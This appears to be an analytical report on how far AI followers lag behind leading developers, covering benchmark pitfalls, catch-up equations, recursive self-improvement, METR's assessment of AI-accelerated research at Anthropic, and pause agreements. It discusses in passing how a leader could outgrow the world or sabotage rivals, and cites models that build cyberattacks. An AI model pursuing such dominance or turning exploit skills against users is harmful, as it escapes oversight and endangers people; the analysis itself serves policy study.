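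Counting back can also miss the longest-lasting gaps, because researchers can measure how long a gap lasted only after a follower has closed it. In Epoch AI's September data, no open-weight model had yet reached the level that GPT-5.5 Pro reached in April.

### Why percentages mislead

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the best Chinese models 3 percent behind their American rivals. The gap had been 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). These figures came from LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

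In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, Tom's Hardware reported. Kimi's score was 28 percent lower. Chinese developers are unlikely to have fallen that far behind in two months.

The percentage gap between two models depends on where the scale starts and how hard the questions are. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores only 22 percent below Claude Fable 5, which came out more than three years later. Kimi K3 scores 3 percent below Fable 5, the same percentage as in Bloomberg's comparison, but it was more than four months behind the leaders.

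Scores also bunch together as models approach the top of a test. DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 points on LiveBench and Anthropic's missed 16.6, so DeepSeek's missed 14 percent more. The gap in scores may have narrowed from 15 percent to 3 partly because the leaders had fewer points left to gain.

On a newer test, the same lag can produce a much larger gap in scores. The best score on Epoch AI's furniture test rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. At that rate, a follower seven months behind would score about 36 points lower.

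Artificial Analysis changed its tests between June and November, so its index scores from those months are not directly comparable. In June, yaroslavvb recorded GLM-5.2 at 51 and Claude Fable 5 at 60, a difference of 9 points. The 18-point difference in November therefore does not show that the gap doubled. The change in tests would also explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in November, scored lower than GLM-5.2 had in June. Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests, one of which measures how often a model makes things up.

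Rankings can mislead in the same way. NDTV reported that in July, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top the testing company Arena's coding leaderboard. But seven models already on sale scored higher on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench, but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

### The race among American developers

The leading American developers are closer to each other than to most of their followers. The leader on Epoch AI's index changed five times between January 2025 and August 2026, although OpenAI led for most of that period. Google took first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 31, 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 after 16 days. Google regained first place with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and held it for 23 days. OpenAI then led for six months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic also had the top model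 on the Artificial Analysis index in late November 2025.

Some of these changes were too small to show which model was better. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but each score had a margin of error of about 3 points.

The table shows the best score of each developer at four dates.

| Date | First | Second | Third | First to third | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2025 | OpenAI, 142.7 | Google, 135.2 | Anthropic, 134.3 | 8.4 points | 129.0 |
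| June 30, 2025 | OpenAI, 147.5 | Google, 145.8 | Anthropic, 143.0 | 4.5 points | 133.0 |
| December 31, 2025 | OpenAI, 155.1 | Google, 153.1 | Anthropic, 150.0 | 5.1 points | 133.0 |
| August 13, 2026 | Anthropic, 162.5 | OpenAI, 161.7 | Google, 157.1 | 5.4 points | 155.2 |

Since mid-2025 the gap between the first and third American developers has stayed at around 5 points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. Anthropic went from third to first in less than six months, so a lead of that size is not decisive. In August 2026, Kimi K3 was slightly ahead of Google's best model, but by November Google's newer models had overtaken every Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index.

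Meta has far more money than any Chinese AI developer, but it has fallen well behind the leaders. It was one month behind when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and almost seven months behind when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Epoch AI's list contains no better Meta model for the next year, so by early April 2026 Meta's lag had grown to 19 months.

Meta then released Muse Spark, which was less than five months behind the leading models. A follower with enough chips and staff can therefore skip several generations and make up more than a year with one release. Getting in front is harder, as Meta's next two models were about seven and six months behind, no closer than the models of the Chinese developers, which had much smaller budgets.

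### Models that outsiders cannot test

Like the comparison of GPT-4 with its rivals, these estimates use release dates, so they leave out any months for which a developer held back a finished model. If delay means that waiting time, then

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

The delay before a leading model's release can be as long as the follower's lag. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI made o3's results public on December 20, 2024 and released the model on April 16, 2025. A follower that matched o3 in mid-August 2025 would have been four months behind counting from the release, but almost eight months behind counting from the results. Followers also hold models back, though they have less reason to do so when a better model is already on sale.

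Developers release some models only to selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it to find and fix security flaws, because it could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. Epoch AI estimated the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills.

The restriction did not keep rivals far behind for long. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar strengths to Mythos Preview. In one test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). One test cannot show that the models were equally good overall, and Fasano,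 Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

The most striking evidence of a hidden lead came from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI could benchmark the model, so none of the indexes included it when the papers appeared.

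If OpenAI released the model in January 2027 and a follower matched it in April, counting back to the release would give a lag of three months. But the follower would have matched the model at least six months after OpenAI first had it. Anthropic and Google may also have had unreleased models just as good. The papers are therefore better evidence that OpenAI had a larger lead over developers that release their best models quickly than that it had a larger lead over its closest American rivals.

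## What happens to a lead when AI does the research, 2023 to 2026

An AI developer that keeps its best model from outsiders can still use it for its own research. If the model makes that research much faster, rivals have more to copy each month and may not keep up. The result of the catch-up equation depends heavily on whether AI speeds up only the leader's research, both the leader's and the follower's, or copying as well.

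In the base example, the leader grows at a rate of 1, the follower grows at 0.4 through its own work, and diffusion closes the gap at a rate of 1.2 a year. The leader is 1.65 times as capable as the follower and 6 months ahead.

### When AI speeds up only the leader

Suppose the leader's AI raises its growth rate from 1 to 4, and the follower gets no such help. The gap widens until diffusion makes up the whole difference between the two sides' own research:

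gap = (4 − 0.4)/1.2 = 3

calendar lag = 3/4 of a year = 9 months

A gap of 3 on the logarithmic scale means the leader is e³, or about 20, times as capable as the follower, though its lead in time has grown by only half. If the leader then stopped, the follower would need 23 months to catch up, because nine tenths of the follower's growth had come from copying.

Measuring the lead in months is even more misleading during the transition. The lag falls to 4 months at first, because the widening gap gives the follower more to copy and it moves quickly through levels that the leader reached slowly before the speed-up. The lag takes about nine months to return to 6 months, and by then the leader is 7.4 times as capable as the follower.

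Now suppose AI speeds up the follower's research and copying fourfold as well. The gap is (4 − 1.6)/4.8 = 0.5, the same as in the base example, and the leader covers it in an eighth of a year.

| What AI speeds up fourfold | Leader's capability relative to follower's | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.65 times | 6 months | 9 months |
| The leader's research | 20 times | 9 months | 23 months |
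| Both sides' research | 7.4 times | 6 months | 9 months |
| Both sides' research and the copying | 1.65 times | 1.5 months | 2.3 months |

A lag of 1.5 months would be hard to achieve. Epoch AI estimated that a developer could need three months just to train a model it fully understood. AI would have to shorten that training as well as help engineers work out what the leader had done.

### When the leader's growth feeds on itself

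Those examples give the leader a higher speed that then stays constant. With recursive self-improvement, its speed would keep rising as its AI got better. Let A be the leader's level on the logarithmic scale and B the follower's. The leader's growth rises in proportion to its level at rate r, and the follower only copies:

change in A per year = r × A

change in B per year = d × (A − B)

If r = 1, the leader's level and its growth rate both multiply by about 2.7 every year. The follower soon settles at a fixed fraction of the leader's level. For the fraction c to stay constant, B must grow in the same proportion as A, so r × c = d × (1 − c), which gives

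c = d/(r + d) = 1.2/2.2 ≈ 0.55

The lag is the time the leader took to get from 55 percent of its present level to where it is now:

calendar lag = ln(1/c)/r ≈ 0.61 years, or about 7 months

The gap is the other 45 percent of the leader's level, so it grows without limit as the leader improves. The table starts with the leader at level 1 and the follower at 0.5, as far apart as in the base example.

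| Year | Leader's growth rate | Leader's capability relative to follower's | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.65 times | 6 months |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| 2 | 7.4 | 29 times | 7 months |
| 3 | 20 | About 9,200 times | 7 months |

A shortage of chips or of new ideas would probably slow the leader before it got as far as the last row shows, so that row is not a forecast. Under Yudkowsky's equation, in which growth rises exponentially with the level, the gap would widen even faster.

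Faster copying delays this outcome but can't prevent it. If the follower copied ten times as fast, it would be only a month behind, and each gap in the table would appear about 21 months later. The follower falls further behind because it does no research of its own. If its AI sped up its research as much as the leader's AI did at the same level, the gap would change by (r − d) × G a year. With r at 1 and d at 1.2, the gap would slowly close.

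### Whether one country could outgrow the world

In 2025 Tom Davidson asked whether feedback of this kind could let one country grow until it produced most of the world's output, without conquering anyone. He proposed that growth would speed up as the economy got larger, because AIs and robots would build more AIs and robots and improve their designs.

Suppose the leading country starts with 25 percent of world output. Its output doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, then in a month and a half. The rest of the world goes through the same acceleration six months later. By the end of the fourth doubling, the leader makes 57 percent of world output, although the others are only six months behind. If everyone had grown at the same constant rate, its share would have stayed at 25 percent.

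Davidson thought copying would hold the leader back, because he expected copying to speed up along with everything else. In an economy growing 100 times as fast, goods would reach other countries and people there would adopt them sooner. Imitators start with clues, such as the product itself or a public demonstration, so Davidson saw no reason why AI should speed up inventing more than copying. He also expected the leading country's companies to sell abroad, since AI is worth more when it can direct foreign workers and factories. Other governments could then tax what those factories made.

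Kokotajlo repeated his view that leaks and spying happen at human speed, and he thought the same of taking products apart. He argued that if the leader progresses 100 times as fast as today and a rival's engineers still need months to work out how its product was made, the product will be obsolete before they finish. He also expected spying to become harder once AIs had replaced the employees who leak. Davidson agreed about spies and hackers but thought they accounted for little of the diffusion between countries. He believed OpenAI had helped its rivals more than they had, by selling and describing its reasoning model o1.

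Kokotajlo was picturing followers as human engineers copying the work of AIs, while Davidson was picturing engineers with AIs nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo accepted that if every major country had such AIs, copying might speed up almost as much as inventing. They still disagreed about how good a follower's AIs would be. Davidson estimated that during a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead could amount to a millionfold difference in effective computing power. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers who think four times as fast and are much smarter. He conceded that followers might fail to catch up from that far behind, at least until the leader ran out of ways to improve its software.

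After that, followers would soon have AIs about as good as the leader's, and the outcome would depend on how much the leader had built in the meantime. Davidson thought the leader might need years to build a dominant industry. Kokotajlo thought months could be enough, and that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead.

Davidson's best counterexample was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. It could refuse a bad offer from the leader, wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could hack ASML, buy it or go directly to its suppliers. But ASML keeps important knowledge offline and in its employees' heads, and rebuilding its machines from its suppliers' parts would take many months even for very capable AIs. Davidson's argument is more convincing than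 Kokotajlo's if the lead lasts only six months. As Davidson pointed out, his argument would be much weaker if the leader could sabotage its rivals and so remain the only one with very capable AIs for years.

### Whether the feedback has started

The leading developers have described AI's effect on their own research differently. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its progress. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its top executives, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true, because AI might contribute a great deal but only enough to offset the growing difficulty of research problems.

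The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR concluded that by October 2026, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had on average from March 2024 to October 2025.

| What is compared | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |
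| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Benchmark scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People still direct the research and use AI mostly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

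Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure in informal polls. Those who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these answers little weight. Even if they were accurate, the company would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at work that used to take 55 percent of their time, and the rest takes as long as before, they finish the whole job only twice as fast.

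The lower figure for all developers is a reason for caution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: earlier tests understated Anthropic's models, or Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. Catching up may also have contributed, since Anthropic was behind OpenAI and Google at the end of 2025 and could learn from both. METR's estimate also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable choices in the analysis. The benchmarks use easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

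Even so, some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledged that the released models alone might show only a single step up with Claude Mythos, but the unreleased ones make that explanation hard to sustain. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much its work was speeding up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for this risk.

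Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish also worried about giving others a road map. If they are right, the speed-up depends partly on methods that rivals could copy if they knew them, and keeping those methods secret slows diffusion while the leader is getting faster.

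METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. METR did not measure how fast followers copy. If Anthropic's growth rate doubled and nothing else in the base example changed, Anthropic would end up 3.8 times as capable as the follower and 8 months ahead.

### Selling the model or keeping it

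A leader that sells its best model also sells it, directly or through resellers, to rivals trying to catch up. Those rivals can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation, and they can use it to write code and plan experiments. The second use speeds up their research even if the leader blocks distillation completely.

The self-feeding example gives some idea of the cost to the leader. Suppose the follower has enough chips and staff to do 40 percent as much research as the leader could with the same models:

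| How the follower does research | Calendar lag | Gap as a share of the leader's level |
|---|---|---|
| It only copies | 7 months | 45% |
| With its own models | 5 months | 33% |
| With the leader's best model | 4 months | 27% |

If the leader sells its best model, its lead takes a little over two months longer to reach any given size. The lead still grows without limit, because the follower has less than half of the leader's research capacity. Serving customers also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. But it brings in income, and a developer that has to pay for next year's chips may well prefer the money.

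A leader can compromise by selling an older model and keeping the newest to itself. Anthropic was already doing so in 2026, at least for some months at a time. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Competition limits how long a developer can wait. If OpenAI and Anthropic have equally good models and one withholds its own, the other gets the customers, and followers can still buy access to a leading model. A single developer far ahead of the rest, or a government that controlled all the leading developers, could hold models back for longer.

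Delaying model releases also slows the followers who learn from those models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers a case in which American developers keep building at full speed but release each model six months later than they do now. If learning from American models saves Chinese developers about six months, the delay would set them back by roughly that much. Chinese models might still appear about seven months behind by release date, as before, while the true lag had grown to about 13 months.

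### How long a leader could pause

A leader might also stop or slow down, for example to make its AI safer. Gan modelled how long it could do so without losing its lead. The model measures capability from 0, an AI that can do machine-learning engineering by itself, to 1, an AI that is better than human scientists in every field. In the model, a leader going at full speed takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, and it gets from 0.5 to 1 in about the last three months.

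The follower starts six months behind. It improves through its own research and through diffusion, which closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. Its research speeds up as it gets more chips and better models, and the better models alone make that research ten times as fast between 0 and 1.

Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan calculated from them that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. This share depends heavily on the assumed lag. In a simpler version with constant speeds, it is 94 percent for a follower four months behind and 58 percent for one eight months behind.

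A leader that only slows down can stay ahead for much longer. In the model, a leader at full speed uses half of its computing power for research into better AI, but it could cut that share to 0.86 percent and never lose the lead. If it cut the share to 0.5 percent and put a quarter of its computing power into safety, it would lose the lead after about 20 months. The minimum share is so low because the follower's research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability, and because research speed rises with the square root of computing power. The minimum would be considerably higher if the follower had better researchers or more chips.

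Anything that weakens the follower keeps the leader ahead for longer. Halving the diffusion rate raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months.

Gan mainly studies an agreement in which both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. The capability gap stays the same, but the time needed to close it shrinks. A follower that secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, while one that restarts after a year needs 8.6 months and one that restarts after two years needs 5.7. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8.

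Gan chose the values of winning and cooperating for illustration, so the 18.9 months is not a prediction about any real treaty. The shrinking catch-up time depends much less on those values. It shrinks because chips accumulate while their owners aren't allowed to use them for research, and a limit on new chips would make it shrink more slowly. The model also keeps the diffusion rate constant while AI speeds up research. If AI sped up copying too, as Davidson expects, a leader would have less time than in the model.

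### How far behind China would be by itself

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down, but argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as warning that Chinese projects would otherwise "pull ahead". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, also linked slowing down to the American lead. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, he put that lead at six to nine months and said every month counted.

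On December 1, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) objected to this use of the lead in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They asked what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. The progress China makes with its own chips, researchers and data would continue. China also makes progress by drawing on the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage and the use of American models for research, and much of that progress would stop if the Americans produced nothing new.

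The catch-up equation supports them. Each follower in this table is six months behind a leader that grows at a rate of 1:

| Follower's own growth rate | Diffusion rate | Time to draw level if the leader stops | If the leader works at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 15 months | Never draws level |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 9 months | Never draws level |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 6 months | Draws level after 13 months |

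Whether a leader six months ahead could safely work at half speed indefinitely, or would lose its lead in just over a year, therefore depends on how much of the follower's progress is its own.

ChinaTalk tries to quantify China's own progress using work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. IFP calculated from the past relationship between computing power and capability that this difference alone should put China about 13 months behind. It then estimated that distillation recovers about half of that gap, or 6.5 months. The article suggests that following is probably worth slightly more than that, because a developer that waits a few months can also buy the same training tasks for much less.

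If IFP is right and the American developers stopped, the Chinese ones would probably catch up in 6.5 to 13 months. The shorter time assumes they could keep up their present pace, and the longer that they had to rely entirely on their own research. Gan's assumption of 12 months is within this range. However, the estimate of how much distillation contributes rests on very little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Chinese developers may also get more out of each chip than Americans do, in which case their own progress is faster than calculated. ChinaTalk doubts that they do, because developers with more chips can test more ideas.

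Limits on computing power might shorten the United States' lead less than they seem to. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each of its four doublings adds a little over three months. American developers that gave up half of their computing power would therefore lose about three months of their lead, rather than half of it. This holds at the recent speed of progress, but each doubling would add fewer months if AI made research faster.

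ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably keep its lead. This conclusion is more convincing for a moderate slowdown than for a complete stop, and it depends on American defences against distillation, which Anthropic says have cut the data that rivals collect by 90 to 99 percent. Those defences hide a model's reasoning but not the steps it takes when it edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, so coding skills, which matter most for automating AI research, remain easier to copy.

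Nobody has settled how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted to widen the lead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. A figure in months would not be enough, because a six-month lead could mean a much larger gap in capability once AI speeds up research.
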